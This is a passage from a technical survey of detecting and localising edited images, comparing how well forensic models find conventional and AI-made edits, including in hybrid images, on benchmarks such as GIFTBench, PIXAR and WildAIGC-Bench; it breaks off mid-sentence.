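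Detecting that an image has been edited carries over better between edit types than locating the edit. TruFor trained on copy-move has a localization F1 of only 0.23 on AI edits, but its detection AUROC on them is 0.80.

Whether training transfers better from splices to AI edits or the other way depends on the network. SparseViT, a newer localiser, scored 0.60 on AI edits after training on splices and 0.49 on splices after training on AI edits. PSCC-Net scored 0.23 on AI edits after training on splices and 0.61 on splices after training on AI edits. It located splices better after training on AI edits than after training on splices, where it scored 0.51.

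Existing localisers show the same gap without retraining. A version of TruFor trained on conventional datasets scored 0.61 on GIFTBench's splices and 0.22 on its AI edits.

TruFor's average F1 on 12 outside datasets was 0.56 after training on the GIFTBench mixture, compared with 0.42 after training on CASIA v2, an older splicing and copy-move collection. With the GIFTBench mixture, F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.92 on AutoSplice, a set of DALL-E 2 edits, but fell on two conventional sets, from 0.72 to 0.64 on CASIA v1 and from 0.32 to 0.16 on NIST16.

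### GIFTBench images that can carry both kinds

The remaining 16,677 images in *GIFTBench* combine edits in two ways. A Fusion image starts with a single edit, and a latent diffusion model then repaints a narrow band around the edit's boundary, leaving every pixel outside the band unchanged. If the first edit was a splice, the image mixes conventional and AI editing, and the AI edit covers the seam that many localisers look for. A forger might do the same to hide a rough cut-out.

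A Multi-Source image combines two to four edits made separately from the same photograph. A program places the edited pieces onto the original background and keeps a mask of the pixels in each one. A picture could therefore contain both a spliced lamp and an AI-generated dog. *GIFTBench* does not state how many of these images mix conventional and AI edits, so its scores on them do not measure performance on hybrids specifically.

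The five localisers, trained only on single edits, all did worse on the composites than on matched single edits. On Fusion images, the drop in F1 ranged from 0.016 for IML-ViT to 0.115 for SparseViT, and TruFor fell from 0.884 to 0.814. On Multi-Source images, the drop ranged from 0.033 for Mesorch to 0.147 for TruFor, which fell from 0.817 to 0.670. The size of that last drop is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives TruFor 0.819 on Multi-Source images. Maps of SparseViT's attention suggest that one cause is that a second edited region can draw the network away from the first, making its mask incomplete or too large.

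These images are the easier kind of hybrid. Every piece sits on an original background, as in the street photograph after round 2. No model regenerates the finished picture, so the benchmark cannot test what happens when a later round erases the camera and JPEG traces of an earlier one.

### Mixed edits over recorded rounds

No public dataset found so far contains ordinary photographs with successive conventional and AI edits and a mask and label for every round. MultiEdit comes closest because Liu and colleagues knew the order in which the AI tools and OpenCV had edited each face.

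It is still quite different from the street photograph, because it has only faces and none of its conventional edits is a splice or a copy-move. Liu and colleagues kept a sequence only if the structural similarity between the pictures before and after each round was between 0.4 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. This leaves out very light edits, possibly including faint retouching.

The missing dataset could be built with existing editing tools, since current datasets already use all the necessary ones, but its makers would have to save the image after every round of editing. Nobody can reliably tell from the final image alone which pixels each round changed, and once a model has regenerated the whole scene, it is unclear what the correct answer would be.

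### Which pixels count as edited when a model rebuilds them all?

A mask of the whole picture is no help after full regeneration, so dataset makers need a narrower rule.

The simplest labeling rule is to mark the region that the user asked the model to change. *GDD* (2026), a set of altered satellite and aerial images, does this for its regenerated images. The rule takes little extra work because the inpainting tool already needs a mask as input. Instruction-based editors take no mask, so Wang and colleagues built the masks in PromptForge-350k automatically, by aligning each edited image with its original and comparing their content.

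Shang and colleagues object to region masks even where they exist. A model asked to change a marked region may leave many pixels inside it almost untouched, and it may also alter the light or colour just outside. A localiser that correctly marks a new glow around an object then loses points, while one that merely outlines the object gains them. PIXAR instead labels each pixel by how much it changed:

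difference = |original pixel − edited pixel|

label = edited if difference > τ, otherwise unedited

The default threshold τ is 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A street pixel that the autoencoder shifts from 118 to 121 changes by 0.012 and counts as unedited. A car pixel that shifts by 60 steps changes by 0.24 and counts as edited. A lower threshold catches fainter changes. PIXAR also includes the raw differences, so other researchers can choose their own threshold.

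This rule can miss an edit that matters. In one of the paper's examples, a model replaces a black oven with a similar black oven, and most pixels barely change. Shang and colleagues discard an image if the changed pixels overlap with less than 20% of the requested region. They also discard images in which the model repainted large areas outside the target or scattered changed pixels across the background. These filters make PIXAR's labels cleaner, but they also remove many of the regenerated images that are hardest to label.

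To test the effect of the labels, the researchers trained detectors on the same images with two kinds of label. LISA, a general segmentation model, and SIDA, a detector built on it, learned from region masks. PIXAR-7B-Lite learned from the thresholded differences. The test set used thresholded differences as the correct answer:

| Detector | Training labels | Recall | IoU | AUROC over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
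| LISA-7B | Region masks | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.550 |
| SIDA-7B | Region masks | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.550 |
| PIXAR-7B-Lite | Pixel differences | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.552 |
| PIXAR-7B, all training data | Pixel differences | 0.298 | 0.181 | 0.622 |

Shang and colleagues present this as evidence that detectors learn the wrong thing from region masks. But the comparison favours their own model, the only one trained on the kind of label used in the test. PIXAR-7B-Lite also has almost the same pixel AUROC as the other two, so it is hardly better at ranking edited pixels above unedited ones. Most of its gain seems to come from marking more pixels as edited. All four detectors are weak, and their scores are much stronger evidence that the benchmark is hard than that one labelling rule is right.

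When Shang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 for both training and testing, the IoU of PIXAR-7B fell from 0.181 to 0.120. They conclude that fine changes are a better training signal. Another possible reason for the drop is that a higher threshold leaves smaller targets, which are harder to overlap. Either way, IoU scores measured at different thresholds cannot be compared directly with each other, or with scores from datasets of region masks.

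Every labelling rule is harder to apply to a hybrid image. If the labeller compares the street photograph after round 3 with the original, the man, the missing sign and the car all appear in one map that doesn't distinguish them. If the labeller compares it with the picture after round 2, the map shows only the car and anything else the editor shifted, so the earlier edits are lost. Labelling all three edits separately requires the masks from the earlier rounds and a correction for any shift or crop by the final editor.

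### Edited images found in circulation

Researchers commissioned or generated the edits in the datasets above. People who circulate a picture as evidence may choose other subjects and tools, and the picture may have been screenshotted and compressed along the way. Nichols and colleagues found that changing the source of the photographs, such as from everyday photographs to news pictures, substantially affects how well localisers work.

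Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected images already in circulation. They ran scheduled searches with GPT, Gemini and Qwen to find candidates on news sites, fact-checking sites and social media, and used GPT to write provisional labels. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each image, such as an admission by its creator, a published investigation or a comparison with the original photograph. The team did not select images with an AI-image detector, which would have favoured fakes that detectors already catch. The benchmark has 600 images that AI generated or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

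This method can include only images whose creation someone has documented, so it misses successful forgeries that nobody has exposed. The labels record whether AI was involved, but not whether someone also edited the picture by conventional means, so some of the 600 images may well be unmarked hybrids.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and models. They scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted:

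| Group | Number tested | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Language models specialised in forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models that read images | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Each of the ten visual detectors did worse on this benchmark than its average on eight earlier ones. B-Free, the best of them, fell from 86.9% to 66.6%. For 222 of the 600 AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 systems labeled the image real.

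Part of the general-purpose models' lead comes from information outside the picture's pixels. For 126 AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the file as found online and a crop without the surrounding post. Cropping raised the share that visual detectors detected by 5.0 points on average and lowered the general-purpose models' share by 12.8 points. GPT judged a picture of a train fake because of a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then judged the same scene real once the crop had removed the mark. These models can also use knowledge of events. Kimi judged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames fake partly because the sign had survived the fire.

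Neither advantage helps much with a small edit to an ordinary scene. For 20 of the AI edits, the benchmark also has the original photograph, and a system passes only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. On 17 of the 20 pairs, more than half of the systems accepted both pictures as real. One pair comes from a case reported by the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, in which somebody submitted an edited photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The edit removed two parked vehicles from in front of a shop and left most of the scene unchanged. None of the 24 systems told the two pictures apart.

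Twenty pairs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the test requires only a verdict on the whole image, not a mask. But the result is consistent with tests of small pasted-back edits on constructed datasets.

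## How can one model locate both kinds of edit?

The simplest approach is to train one localiser on both kinds of edit, but TruFor's results with the *GIFTBench* mixture showed that this can improve performance on AI edits while reducing it on conventional ones.

Researchers have tried five ways to make one model better at locating both kinds of edit: training on much larger mixed datasets, training on pairs of original and edited images, modelling what real photographs look like, choosing among specialised detectors, and making frequent small updates. Those who tested both kinds of edit did so in separate images, and no one reported a score on images known to be hybrid.

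### Does mixed training blur the evidence?

In *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a larger mixture is not enough by itself. They use the four fields described in the first section: faces, wholly AI-generated pictures, manipulated photographs and documents. Each field has its own traces, such as the faint pulse signal that a video of a face can show.

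A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. Du and colleagues argue that a network trained on all four fields keeps mainly the features the fields share and loses those that matter in only one. They call this a collapse of the feature space.

To test the idea, they started from CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions. They retrained all of its weights, first on one field at a time and then on all four together. They did the same with SICA, their own remedy. The table gives the AUROC on each field:

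| Test field | All weights retrained, that field only | All weights retrained, four fields | SICA, that field only | SICA, four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.924 | 0.923 |
| Wholly AI-generated | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| Manipulated photographs | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Documents | 0.866 | 0.808 | 0.889 | 0.865 |

Adding the other three fields lowered the retrained network's scores by 0.03 to 0.06. That supports the argument, although "collapse" is a strong word for a drop of this size.

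SICA freezes CLIP's weights and trains only a small correction to its attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to each other:

new weights = frozen weights + (α/r) × B × A

A and B are narrow matrices of width r, which is 8 here. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the frozen part has 1,000,000 weights, while A and B together have 16,000. The frozen part already separates faces, documents and outdoor scenes, so the correction from A and B can build on that separation instead of overwriting it. SICA performed almost as well on manipulated photographs when its training data also included the other fields.

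This evidence bears on hybrid images less directly than it seems, because Du and colleagues group local AI edits with splicing and copy-move. Their comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of training on both kinds of edit together. They instead measure the conflict between manipulated photographs and wholly AI-generated pictures. The retrained network scored 0.416 on manipulated photographs after training only on AI-generated pictures, and 0.471 on AI-generated pictures after training only on manipulated photographs, both worse than guessing. This conflict matters for fully regenerated hybrids, which resemble both groups.

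In a further test, researchers measured accuracy separately on the two kinds of local edit. They trained SICA on 80,000 images covering 26 types of fakery and tested it on 72 other types. Its accuracy was 85.4% on local edits by generative models and 85.1% on the rest of the manipulated photographs, compared with 83.5% and 79.3% for CLIP with all weights retrained. One network can therefore detect both kinds of edit with useful accuracy. But SICA does not produce masks, so these results do not show that one network can locate both.

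### Training one large model on everything

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a much larger attempt that does produce masks. A team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group trained the model, DeFakerOne, on 12.5 million images. Several of SICA's researchers have worked on the same team, so this is not an independent reply to their argument.

DeFakerOne combines InternVL2-2B, a vision-language model, with SAM2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects. InternVL2-2B looks at the picture and answers a question such as whether it shows signs of tampering. To get a tampering score, DeFakerOne takes the probabilities of eight possible first words of the answer, rescales them to add up to 1, and sums those for "Yes", "Yeah", "True" and "Sure". A score above 0.5 means altered. InternVL2-2B also passes a set of learned signals to SAM2, which draws the mask.

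The training images fall into four groups, each with real examples: 3.6 million for wholly AI-generated pictures, 3.3 million for manipulated photographs, 3.1 million for faces and 2.5 million for documents. About 5.8 million of them are private, which makes the result hard to reproduce. The part of the model that draws masks was trained on only 340,000 images of documents and natural scenes.

The table gives F1 for locating edits in photographs:

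| Test set | Kind of edit | DeFakerOne | Mesorch | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | Conventional | 0.785 | 0.840 | 0.692 |
| COVERAGE | Conventional | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.522 |
| Columbia | Conventional | 0.809 | 0.890 | 0.859 |
| NIST16 | Conventional | 0.656 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| CocoGlide | AI | 0.620 | 0.162 | 0.205 |
| AutoSplice | AI | 0.457 | 0.249 | 0.393 |

DeFakerOne averages 0.74 on the four conventional sets and 0.54 on the two AI sets. It is the more balanced localiser, although Mesorch scores higher than it on two of the conventional sets. The AI sets contain edits by GLIDE and DALL-E 2, both old models, so the table is weak evidence of performance on edits by current models.

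Detection is again much easier than localisation. On AutoSplice, DeFakerOne separates edited from unedited pictures almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its masks have an F1 of only 0.457.

#### Which training data help and which hurt

The Ant Group team changed the training mixture in stages and measured performance in each field after each change. When they added about 14 million face images to the 2.3 million they already had, performance on faces fell by 4.9%. Adding manipulated photographs raised performance in that field by about 16.5% and also helped with wholly AI-generated pictures, but it lowered performance on faces and documents.

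Their most relevant experiment for hybrid images started with a model trained only on the manipulated-photograph data, then added wholly AI-generated pictures and documents to the training set. Performance rose on all three test sets of AI edits, by 9.5% on CocoGlide, 13.8% on OpenSDI and 20.4% on AutoSplice, but the average over all the photograph test sets fell by 1.6%.

Since the average fell while scores on those three sets rose, scores on the other sets must have fallen. The paper's detection tests use nine photograph sets. If the percentages are percentage points and the average covers all nine sets, the other six lost nearly 10 points on average. Most of those six contain conventional edits, so in this experiment the data that improved the detection of AI edits made the detection of conventional edits worse.

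The team concludes that training data help when they come from similar editing operations, regardless of field. For example, an inpainted patch has more in common with a generated picture than with a copied piece of wall. Their remedy is to use comparable amounts of data from each field. When they later added more documents and AI-generated pictures to a fuller mixture, performance on both rose by about 6%, while performance on manipulated photographs changed by only about 1.2%.

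They also compared mixed models with specialists trained on a single field. The table gives accuracy on OpenMMSec, the test collection that Du and colleagues assembled:

| Training data | Manipulated photographs | Wholly AI-generated | Faces | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matching field only | 0.746 | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.895 |
| Mixture of 2 million, mostly documents | 0.545 | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.897 |
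| Balanced mixture of 12.5 million | 0.911 | 0.964 | 0.895 | 0.901 |

The small, lopsided mixture did worse than the specialists on three of the four fields, as SICA's argument predicts. The large, balanced one beat every specialist, so mixed training need not hurt performance. The comparison does not separate the effect of balance from that of size, because the large mixture has more than six times as many images as the small one. DeFakerOne also trained on many of the public collections that OpenMMSec comes from, so some of the test material may overlap with its training data.

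Adding masks to the training data also improved detection, raising AUROC by an average of 3.3 points across test sets with local edits and by 10.7 points on NIST16. JPEG compression and noise remain a problem. DeFakerOne's accuracy on OpenMMSec averaged 0.76 across several strengths of JPEG compression and 0.65 with added noise.

The 12.5 million images include some "cross-domain composite manipulations", which could be hybrids, but the team gives no separate scores for them.

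Mixing also worked for Mesorch in the BG-REAL study, at least on whole backgrounds. In *Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap*, Liang and Sheng (2026) changed the model's design instead of enlarging the dataset. Their model, FASA, combines frequency traces with features from a frozen CLIP, because AI edits often look realistic up close and leave fewer obvious low-level traces. They report leading scores on OpenSDI and several conventional sets, but again the two kinds of edit were in separate images.

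### Learning from pairs of images

Editing traces are mostly invisible, so nobody can draw a mask of them. A localiser trained on masks may instead learn which objects people like to edit. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this with Pairwise Artifacts Learning (PAL), a stage before mask training in which their network predicts whether one image is an edited version of another.

The pairs come from the groups in EditGroup-45K. A positive pair is an original and an edit made from it, such as the street photograph and the same photograph with the man spliced in. There are six kinds of negative pair, and each one makes an easy shortcut fail:

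| Negative pair | Example | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An original and an edit from another group | The street and a kitchen with a pasted lamp | Saying yes whenever one image is edited |
| An original and a harmlessly processed copy | The street and the same picture with a mild filter | Treating any processing as an edit |
| Two edits of the same original | The street with the man, and the street without the sign | Saying yes whenever two scenes match and an edit is present |
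| Two originals from one group | Two source photographs used in the same edit | Saying yes because both belong to one group |
| Two edits from different groups | The street with the man, and the kitchen with the lamp | Relying on general signs of fakery |
| Two originals from different groups | The street and the kitchen, both untouched | Relying on differences in the scene |

The same encoder processes both images, and the network subtracts one set of features from the other:

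difference = |features of image A − features of image B|

It then takes the average and maximum of the difference over the picture, and a small decoder turns these into a probability p that the pair is positive. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a positive pair and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. When p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a positive pair and 2.30 for a negative one. Training lowers the average loss, so the network learns features that change when someone edits a picture and stay much the same otherwise.

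Zhu and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time to see which mattered. Without pairs of two edits of the same original, average F1 on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.587 to 0.539, the largest drop. Without the harmlessly processed copies, F1 rose from 0.826 to 0.852 on CASIA v1, which resembles the training data, but fell to 0.549 on the unfamiliar datasets. Without these copies, the network apparently learned patterns that worked only on images like its training data.

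After the pair stage, a localiser starts with the encoder's weights and trains on masks from four datasets of conventional edits, so its knowledge of AI edits comes from the pairs.

The rise in average F1 from 0.532 to 0.587 covers three unfamiliar datasets of conventional edits and two of AI edits, so it does not show how much localisation improved for each kind. The method also works with existing localisers. Across six datasets, it raised TruFor from 0.562 to 0.610, Mesorch from 0.551 to 0.585 and CAT-Net from 0.545 to 0.581.

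The researchers measured how strongly the network's features respond along the edges of edited regions before and after the pair stage. The response grew by a factor of 6.3 on CASIA v1, which contains conventional edits, and by factors of 6.6 on AutoSplice and 6.2 on CocoGlide, which contain AI edits. The pair stage therefore affected the features for both kinds of edit about equally, though a stronger response at the edges does not necessarily mean a better mask.

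The method is weaker on fully regenerated images. In example maps from Zhu and colleagues, it responds at the boundary of manual edits but across much of the picture for full-image AI edits. That is reasonable when every pixel has changed, but it would not help anyone find the red car in the street photograph. The method should work better on a hybrid whose last round is a pasted-back edit, because both edits would keep their boundaries.

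### Modelling what real photographs look like

A detector that learns the traces of known edits becomes outdated whenever someone releases a new editor. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification*, try to model real photographs instead, assuming that every edit makes a picture less like a real photograph. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated and manipulated images, lists another method of this type, GIFL, which learns the features of unaltered content.

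Zhang and colleagues' model, IFA-Net, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. This one had trained on a large collection of real photographs. It is not the autoencoder inside a diffusion model, whose trace many AI-image detectors rely on. IFA-Net works in two stages:

1. The frozen masked autoencoder reconstructs the picture. A segmentation network receives the picture and the reconstruction error, and draws a rough mask of the suspicious areas.
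2. A second reconstruction uses the rough mask as a guide and reconstructs the suspicious areas worse than before, which makes the error there larger. The same segmentation network then draws the final mask from the picture and the new error.

The guidance in the second stage is a simple formula applied to the encoder's features:

new feature = γ × old feature + β

A small network calculates γ and β from the rough mask. If a feature is 2, γ is 1.5 and β is 0.3, the new feature is 2 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 3.3. The second-stage decoder is trainable, so it can learn to respond to these changes. The encoder stays frozen and keeps what it learned from real photographs.

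The table gives F1 for IFA-Net, for DcDsDiff (a localiser that itself uses a diffusion model) and for TruFor:

| Test set | Kind of edit | IFA-Net | DcDsDiff | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSDI | AI | 0.620 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| GIT10K | AI | 0.963 | 0.864 | 0.815 |
| CocoGlide | AI | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.552 |
| Inpaint32K | AI | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Average | AI | 0.855 | 0.774 | 0.639 |
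| IMD2020 | Conventional | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| NIST16 | Conventional | 0.974 | 0.915 | 0.522 |
| CASIA | Conventional | 0.587 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| Average | Conventional | 0.708 | 0.732 | 0.616 |

IFA-Net leads on every AI set. Its conventional average depends heavily on NIST16, and it trails TruFor on both of the others.

The weaker results on splices make sense because a spliced man is a real photograph of a man, and there is no obvious reason why a network that has learned what real photographs look like would reconstruct him badly. The seam or a mismatch with the background might still cause errors. A generated patch better fits the assumption that the network will reconstruct edited regions badly.

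These results are weak evidence that one model can serve both kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues trained IFA-Net on AI edits from OpenSDI and then fine-tuned it separately for each of the other datasets. The scores in the table therefore come from one design with several sets of weights, and an examiner with a suspicious picture would not know which set to use. Fine-tuning may explain IFA-Net's score of 0.974 on NIST16, which has only 564 edited images. DeFakerOne, whose listed public training sets do not include NIST16, scored 0.656 there.

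The two-stage design helps with both kinds of edit. A simple version that fed the picture and the reconstruction error to one network scored 0.770 on AI edits and 0.608 on conventional ones. The complete system scored 0.855 and 0.708.

### Choosing among specialised detectors

If conventional and AI edits need different evidence, one solution is to keep separate detectors and pick the right ones for each picture. *FRAME* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with hand-designed forensic tools from the software library pyIFD. The tools include error level analysis and checks on JPEG compression and sensor noise, and each returns its own map of suspicious areas.

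FRAME calls a combination of tools a path. In training, the researchers ran many paths on each picture and compared the resulting maps with the true mask. They then trained a small network, the selector, to predict a path's score without running it. For a new picture, FRAME samples 50 paths, keeps the five with the highest predicted scores and combines their maps:

final map = w₁ × map 1 + … + w₅ × map 5

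The weights w come from training. The selector and the part that combines the maps have about 44,000 parameters together, and they trained on 8,831 images from CASIA v2. These are the F1 scores on CASIA v1:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of all the tools | 0.251 |
| Best single tool | 0.284 |
| One learned combination for every picture | 0.342 |
| Single best path for each picture | 0.348 |
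| Five best paths for each picture, with learned weights | 0.421 |
| TruFor, not retrained | 0.408 |

Averaging every tool is worse than using the best one, because the tools that find nothing dilute the averaged map. Zhao and colleagues credit most of FRAME's gain to choosing tools for each picture. The table only partly supports this, since using the single best path for each picture scores 0.348, barely above the 0.342 for a fixed combination. Most of the improvement comes from combining several chosen paths.

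Zhao and colleagues also prove that a selector will beat both the average and the best single tool if the selector's predictions are accurate enough and some other path is clearly better on a sizeable share of pictures.

FRAME's training and test sets contain only conventional edits, so it has no results on AI edits. The researchers acknowledge that AI-generated content may lack the camera traces that FRAME's tools rely on. They suggest adding tools for AI edits to the pool, which the design allows. But FRAME takes a suspected type of manipulation as an input. For a hybrid, the user would have to name one type when the picture contains two, and wouldn't normally know either in advance.

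*UniShield* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to make that guess. The model first assigns the picture to one of the four fields. A second model then chooses between two detectors for that field, depending on whether the picture looks wrong in its logic, such as an impossible arrangement of objects, or in its fine detail. Finally, a language model writes a report of the result.

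The choice of field works well on standard tests. UniShield's F1 for locating edits was 0.77 on CASIA v1+ and 0.60 on IMD2020, both conventional sets. Of the two detectors it can use for manipulated photographs, IML-ViT scored 0.76 and 0.39 on these sets and FakeShield scored 0.60 and 0.57, so choosing between them helped more on IMD2020. UniShield's accuracy was 94.2% on wholly AI-generated pictures. The researchers did not test how well it locates AI edits.

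UniShield uses only one detector per picture, which Huang and colleagues chose to avoid conflicts between tools. In their experiment, accuracy on manipulated photographs was 97.1% with one chosen detector, 78.1% when at least half of the detectors had to agree, and 59.7% when a single alarm was enough. Voting did worse because it included unreliable answers from detectors used outside their own field.

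The same rule works poorly for hybrid images. If UniShield sends the street photograph after round 3 to the field of manipulated photographs, a localiser will probably find few traces of the man. If it sends the picture to the field of AI-generated images, the detector there will classify it without producing a mask. A better design for pictures that belong in both fields might divide each one into regions and choose a detector for each region.

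### Updating the model as editors change

Even well-balanced training data goes out of date. *Detective SAM* (Lek, Van Schaik and colleagues, 2026) introduces a localiser that is easy to update and a pipeline, AutoEditForge, that produces the new training images.

Detective SAM makes blurred and noisy copies of the picture and passes them and the original through SAM2's frozen encoder. Earlier research found that the features of AI-generated content shift in a recognisable way under such disturbances. Small trainable layers called adapters use the comparison to correct the features of the original, and another adapter turns them into a heatmap of likely edits. SAM2's frozen decoder then converts the heatmap into a mask. The IoU on the researchers' validation images was 0.505 with the disturbed copies and 0.362 without them.

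The trainable parts have fewer than a million parameters, and training them takes two hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The training set has 10,000 images from SIDA and 8,807 from MagicBrush, two collections of AI edits.

On four unfamiliar sets of AI edits, Detective SAM had an average F1 of 0.420, ahead of TruFor at 0.326. Much of that came from older editors. On AutoSplice, Detective SAM scored 0.603 and TruFor 0.589. AutoEditForge supplied edits by three newer editors, on which every localiser did badly:

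| Localiser | FLUX | Qwen | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.032 |
| SAFIRE | 0.225 | 0.269 | 0.153 |
| Mesorch | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| FakeShield | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Detective SAM | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.208 |
| Detective SAM, updated with FLUX and Qwen edits | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.362 |

The FakeShield row matters for UniShield too, because FakeShield is one of its two detectors for manipulated photographs.

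The update used 500 edits by FLUX and 500 by Qwen. Scores on those two editors more than doubled, as expected after training on them. The rise on Nano Banana from 0.208 to 0.362 is more impressive, because the update contained no Nano Banana edits. But 0.362 is still low, and the model would need examples from any new editor before it worked well on its edits.

Removals are the hardest edits to locate. On Qwen edits, the IoU was 0.230 for object replacements and 0.106 for removals. FLAME showed the same weakness.

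To keep Detective SAM accurate on older AI editors, Lek and colleagues mix the new images with 20% of the original training data, a method called replay. Without replay, its scores on those editors fell. Replay could in principle also preserve a model's ability to locate splicing and copy-move, but Detective SAM never learned to find these because it was trained only on AI edits. The researchers did not test it on conventional edits. They note that such edits lack the signals it uses, so it would need different signals and broader training to find them.

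### How the scores compare

These studies are hard to compare because the same localiser gets very different scores in them. TruFor's F1 on CocoGlide is 0.205 in *Venus-DeFakerOne*, 0.458 in the study by Lek and colleagues and 0.552 in the one by Zhang and colleagues. Differences in image resizing, retraining and the way of calculating F1 could all contribute. A fairer comparison sets each method beside TruFor's result in the same study. The table averages F1 over each study's test sets:

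| Method | Conventional edits | TruFor on the same sets | AI edits | TruFor on the same sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFakerOne | 0.742 | 0.605 | 0.539 | 0.299 |
| IFA-Net, fine-tuned for each set | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.855 | 0.639 |
| FRAME | 0.427 | 0.406 | Not tested | Not tested |
| UniShield | 0.685 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Detective SAM, before updating | Not tested | Not tested | 0.420 | 0.326 |

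The table omits PAL because its average combines both kinds of edit. DeFakerOne is the only method in the table that locates both kinds with a single set of weights and beats TruFor on both. However, its AI test sets are the oldest, and the results of Lek and colleagues show that such scores are a poor guide to performance on newer editors.

A model that scores well on each kind of edit separately may still produce an incomplete mask when one picture contains both. Localisers trained on single edits did worse on the composites in *GIFTBench*, so even if DeFakerOne scores well on splices and on inpainting, it could mark only the man in the street photograph and miss the patch where the sign stood. Those composites could be used for a first test of this once someone labels which ones combine a conventional edit with an AI edit.

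## Can a detector say how each region was edited?

A mask with two values, edited and unedited, does not show how each region was edited. In the street photograph after round 2, it marks the spliced man and the inpainted patch the same way. A labelled map gives them different labels. The network scores each pixel for every label on a list, such as "unedited", "splicing" and "AI inpainting", and assigns the pixel the label with the highest score. This suits a hybrid image because no single label fits the whole picture.

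Researchers score such a map by its mean IoU, which is the average of the IoUs for each label. Suppose the man covers 9,000 pixels and the patch 1,000, and a detector outlines both perfectly but labels both as splicing. The result has an IoU of 1 when scored as a two-valued mask, but as a labelled map it has an IoU of 9,000/10,000 = 0.9 for splicing and 0 for inpainting, so the mean is 0.45.

No study found so far reports a map labelling how each region was edited in images known to be hybrid. The closest studies label the image as a whole, divide it into regions without identifying the edits, or identify the edits in images that contain only one kind of edit.

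### One label for the whole picture

*Hierarchical Fine-Grained Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to label conventional and AI forgeries in one system. It arranges 13 forgery methods in a tree with four levels. The first level separates wholly synthetic pictures from partly altered ones. The second separates diffusion models, GANs, conventional editing and neural networks that alter part of a picture, such as face swappers. The third separates generators that follow a guiding input from those that do not, and the fourth names the method.

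Their network, HiFi-Net, predicts a label at every level and uses each level to adjust the next:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + probability of the parent label)

If the raw score for one diffusion model is 2 and the network is 90% sure of the parent label, the adjusted score is 3.8. If it is only 10% sure, the adjusted score is 2.2. Linking the levels this way slightly raised HiFi-Net's F1 on the finest level, from 0.854 to 0.876. Training a separate network for each level gave an F1 of 0.846. Learning the labels also slightly raised the masks' F1, from 0.950 to 0.969.

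HiFi-Net's mask marks each pixel only as edited or not, and the network assigns each picture a single path through the tree. At the second level, it would have to label the street photograph after round 2 as either conventional editing or a neural method, although both are correct. Guo and colleagues also found that HiFi-Net located diffusion inpainting poorly when its training data had not included any. They suggest that such edits vary more than the rigid copies and removals of conventional tools.

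A more recent benchmark has the same limit. *Unified Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Images via Dual-Stream Artifact Fusion* (Vo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) pools public datasets into NESS, which has 210,776 images in four categories: natural, locally edited, fully synthesised and locally synthesised. The paper's detector, DAFNet, has one branch for the colour image and one for what remains after fixed filters remove the smooth content. A small gating module weights the two branches separately for each area of the image. DAFNet reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 and an AUROC of 0.980 on the NESS test images.

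Those scores are good, but they are averages, so they do not show which categories DAFNet confuses. Pooling is also risky because, if most of the pictures in a category come from one or two older datasets, a network can learn to recognise those datasets by their file format or typical subjects, as a simple classifier did with the first release of BG-REAL. A hybrid after round 2 would belong in two NESS categories at once, "locally edited" and "locally synthesised".

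Multimodal language models, which read both images and text, face the same forced choice in *Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (2025). The model first labels every picture, even an authentic one, as copy-move, deepfake, AI-generated or "others", which includes splicing, removal and local retouching. This label determines how the model examines the picture, so a wrong or incomplete first guess affects every later step. DPEC, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids the single choice by listing several tools for one face, but the list applies to the whole picture and does not match tools to regions.

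### Dividing a picture by source

*SAFIRE* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes a step towards labelling regions, but it doesn't name the edits. Its localiser, which Lek and colleagues also tested on newer editors, divides a picture into source regions, the parts that were captured, generated or manipulated independently. Ideally, it would find three in the street photograph after round 2: the street, the man and the patch.

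SAFIRE first learns to give areas from the same source similar features. The loss for one area, represented by the features q, is:

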